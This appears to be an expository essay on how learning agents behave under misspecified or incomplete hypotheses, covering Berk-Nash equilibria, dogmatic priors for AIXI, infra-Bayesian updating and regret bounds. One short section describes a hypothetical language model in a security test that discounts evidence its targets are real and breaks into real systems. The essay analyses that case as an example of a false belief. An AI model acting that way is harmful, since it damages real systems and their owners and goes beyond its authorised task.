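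Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only a 1/4 and a 3/4 chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After a hundred tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. As the tosses continue, the agent will repeatedly switch between the two hypotheses, and it will nearly always be close to certain of the one it currently favours.

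### When actions determine the data

A planning agent's beliefs affect which route it takes and therefore what data it sees, whereas in Berk's setting the data do not depend on the agent's actions.

Suppose the detour is closed and the agent must choose between a northern and a southern sheet of ice. It considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the northern sheet holds with probability 0.9 and the southern with probability 0.6. The second swaps these numbers. Each sheet actually holds with probability 0.7. An agent that favours the first hypothesis goes north, where it falls more often than it expected. The data from the north fit 0.6 much better than 0.9, so the agent comes to favour the second hypothesis and goes south, where the same thing happens. It keeps switching for ever, and it always expects the sheet it has chosen to hold with probability at least 0.75.

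Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, found cycles of this kind for a monopolist with a wrong model of demand. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that earlier general results relied on the assumption that the agent's action converges. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that it does in one class of models, where states and actions are continuous and a single number summarizes the agent's belief.

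Opening the detour would also stop the cycle on the ice. As soon as the agent assigned neither sheet a probability above 0.8, it would take the detour and get no more data. It would then be on the best route, but its hypotheses would still be wrong.

Esponda and Pouzo describe where an agent can settle in a Markov decision process. For a hypothesis θ, they weight the divergence in each state by how often the agent is there:

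K(m, θ) = Σ m(s, a) · KL( P(· | s, a) ‖ Pθ(· | s, a) )

Here m(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, P is the true transition model, and Pθ is the model under hypothesis θ. A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy and the long-run shares it produces in the true environment. The strategy must be optimal under some belief that assigns probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest K, which are those that best fit the data the strategy produces.

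One of their examples is a seller whose chance of a sale depends on whether it made a sale in the previous period. The seller believes that only the current price matters. Suppose the true probabilities of a sale are:

| | Price 2 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| After no sale | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After a sale | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The best strategy is to charge 2 after a period without a sale and 3 after a sale, which earns an average of 1.8 per period. A seller that always charges 3 sells in half of all periods and earns 1.5. When it occasionally charges 2, it sells 70 percent of the time, so it estimates that this price earns 1.4 per period. Both estimates are correct averages, so the seller has no reason to change, and it permanently earns 0.3 less per period than it could.

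Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the hypotheses satisfy mild conditions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and Ghosh, 2022) extends this result to many problems with infinitely many states and actions. Neither result shows that the agent will reach an equilibrium, and Nyarko's monopolist never does. An equilibrium can be interpreted as a resting point for impatient agents, but for patient agents only if they think they have nothing left to learn.

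The definition places no limits on beliefs about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always takes the detour and believes that p is 0.5 is in equilibrium even if p is actually 0.99 and 0.99 is among its hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo therefore define a stricter equilibrium that persists when the agent occasionally tries other actions.

### A prior that expects disaster

One way to try to solve the problem is to give the agent a larger set of hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, has a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment. It updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected reward. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, but its definition shows what an agent could achieve if it considered every computable environment.

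A prior of this kind works well for prediction. If a program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant, so the choice of prior matters less as the data accumulate.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that nothing similar holds for action. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then mix this environment with an ordinary universal prior, giving the prior ε times the environment's weight. The mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior, still gives every computable environment some weight. But with rewards between 0 and 1, deviating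 is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from it.

Suppose the agent can wait in a shelter on the near shore for a reward of 0.2 per trip, and its prior is dogmatic about waiting there, with ε = 0.1. The agent assigns probability 10/11 to the hypothesis that leaving the shelter reduces all later reward to zero. It therefore values leaving at no more than about 0.09 and stays, although the detour would give it 0.7. Its belief never changes, because the two parts of the prior make identical predictions while it stays.

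The true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI isn't misspecified. It learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what its other options are worth. Giving the true environment some weight therefore guarantees accurate predictions of what the agent will experience under its current policy, but it doesn't guarantee good choices.

The result extends beyond AIXI. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards, a dogmatic prior can make a Bayesian agent keep choosing any action that yields some reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't contain the agent's own mixture of them. However, in MDPs where every state remains reachable, the Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best one as the agent looks further and further ahead.

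Leike and Hutter regard the programming languages behind dogmatic priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into some reference language leaves the problem of choosing the reference language. An ordinary prior can also have the same effect as a dogmatic one. A uniform prior was enough to keep the agent off the ice permanently when it could not recover from a fall.

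They also show that no policy is dominated in the class of all computable environments, because for every policy, some environment gives it more reward than competing policies. The complete class theorem rules out only dominated policies, so it rules out no policies when the agent's hypotheses include every computable environment.

Extra exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior. The agent BayesExp explores in addition to maximizing its reward, and its average shortfall from the best value still available to it falls to zero in every computable environment. But to do this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The shortfall may also fall to zero because the agent is stuck in a trap, where nothing better is still available, as in the "Heaven or Hell" example.

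### Taking a real system for a simulated one

Suppose a language model takes a security test. The testers tell it that its surroundings are simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The model finds evidence that the systems it is attacking are real, discounts it and breaks in. Although the model holds on to a false premise, as it would with a confident false prior, the truth is probably among its hypotheses, because a language model can represent the possibility that a system is real. Its belief can also be tested, unlike a dogmatic prior, because contrary evidence does arrive. The model might give the truth too little weight, or fail to update on what it sees. A false belief also wouldn't fully explain the break-in, because an agent that was 99 percent sure of the simulation would still hold back if it considered harm to a real system 200 times as bad as finishing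 the test was good.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the environment

Real agents can't have AIXI's prior, because they have to compute with their hypotheses, and the world is more complex than any agent in it. Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it. If one player uses that strategy, the other faces an opponent it has ruled out.

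Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses this problem by allowing incomplete hypotheses. For instance, a hypothesis may specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the other digits open. Formally, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, and it counts as true if the environment always stays within the set. As in robust planning, the agent values a plan by its worst result within the set, but it has several hypotheses and has to learn which are true.

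*crisp supra decision processes* illustrates a hypothesis that gives a range of probabilities with the example of a group that protects a population of tigers. If the group acts against poaching, the tigers have a 6 percent chance of dying out locally each year. If it does nothing, the chance is between 8 and 20 percent, depending on how well the tigers' habitats are connected, which is hard to measure and changes over time. A model with one fixed probability would therefore be false, while a model that gives the range is true as long as each year's probability lies within it.

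Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the ice. The first is that anything may happen there, and the second is that the ice holds with a probability of at least 0.85 on every trip. Under the first, the agent is guaranteed only the 0.7 from the detour. Under the second, it is guaranteed 0.75 from crossing. The agent can cross until its observations rule out the second hypothesis, and then keep to the detour. If p is 0.75, it needs about 115 crossings before the observed rate at which the ice holds is three standard errors below 0.85. It loses about 6 in total over those crossings, while the agent that considered only 0.5 and 0.9 loses 0.05 on every trip for ever.

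A uniform prior over p would also have led to the detour in that case. Incomplete hypotheses help more when p isn't fixed. Suppose the ice holds a thousand times and then thaws. The agent with the uniform prior needs 250 falls in a row before its forecast drops below 0.8, while ten are enough for the agent with the two incomplete hypotheses. If the ice really held with probability at least 0.85 on every trip, the chance of ten falls in a row during the first thousand trips would be less than one in 100,000. A Bayesian agent whose prior included thaws could react as quickly, but someone would have to think of thaws in advance.

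The agent can still miss opportunities that its hypotheses don't include. If p is fixed at 0.82, crossing the ice has a value of 0.72, but the agent's second hypothesis is false, and under the first the detour is the better choice. An agent with a uniform prior could discover that crossing is better.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Agents that maximize their worst case tend to reject their own plans once they learn something. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by changing how agents update. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (writing as Diffractor) explains the change with a coin example. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails"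 and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second, so the open question is what to say when it lands heads:

| Answer to heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails" however the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen sees that either answer yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

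The infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This reward, weighted by the probability of tails, is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The agent adds these amounts to what it can still earn, which gives the values in the table, so it says "tails". In general, each member of a hypothesis consists of a weighted probability distribution and a number b for value already settled. When the agent observes an event, it removes the branches that didn't happen and adds their expected reward to b.

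The same method would help Mark with the painted coin in Roger White's puzzle. After looking at the coin, Mark refused a ticket he had planned to buy. If he also counted what he would have gained had the other side landed up, buying would guarantee him 0.1 and refusing could leave him with −0.2, so he would buy. The drawback, which Elga's critics also had to accept, is that the agent's choice now depends on events it knows did not occur.

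### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for problems where the state doesn't change. Given a single distribution instead of a set of them, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

Their main test had two actions, one of which paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying action also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to safe and risky worlds, but the Bayesian agents did:

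| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about a hundred times as high as the Bayesian agent's, because it kept avoiding an action that was nearly always harmless. The test doesn't include a Bayesian agent with an intermediate prior, such as 50 percent, which would be a fairer comparison for an agent that knows nothing about the risk. Such an agent might be just as cautious, because the possible loss is 1,000.

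### Regret bounds

Theoretical work has focused on how fast such agents can learn. The usual measure of regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, which is too strict when the hypotheses describe the environment only in part. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) instead compares the agent with the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. In the ice example, if the ice holds with a probability of at least 0.85 on every trip, the agent is compared with a reward of 0.75 per trip, even if p is really 0.99. Kosoy proves upper and lower bounds on this regret for certain families of bandit problems.

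Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a general class of decision problems. Nature may choose any distribution within the true hypothesis at each step, and may react to what the agent has done before. If several hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, their bound on the regret after T episodes is, apart from logarithms,

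H · √(S³ · A · T)

The best earlier bound grew like T to the power 2/3. After a million episodes, the average loss per episode has shrunk by a factor of 1,000 under the new rate and 100 under the old one. But doubling the number of states multiplies the new bound by 2.8, compared with 1.4 for the best bounds in ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm also takes too much computation to be practical, and nobody knows whether a fast one can achieve the same dependence on T.

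Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case, in which each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the agent's action to the average outcome. The agent begins with a small set of possibilities and chooses the action with the best worst case among them. It repeats the action until the average outcome clearly falls outside what it thought possible, then enlarges the set and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the set's volume by at least a constant factor, so the agent needs only a few of them. It never has to learn about harmful outcomes that don't occur. The regret grows like √T, which is the best possible rate.

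In the fast case, the possible outcomes form a ball. If they form a simplex (the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list), finding the best action is NP-hard, even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. Fast methods exist when the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions, such as two routes across a lake.

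These guarantees still require one of the agent's hypotheses to be true. Including the hypothesis that anything may happen always meets this requirement, but the agent is then guaranteed only what it can get without relying on the environment at all. The guarantees also assume that each round or episode starts afresh, so the agent can recover from its mistakes. If a fall were final and p were 0.75, the agent that tests whether the ice holds at least 85 percent of the time would need about 115 crossings to find out, but on average it would cross safely only three times before falling.
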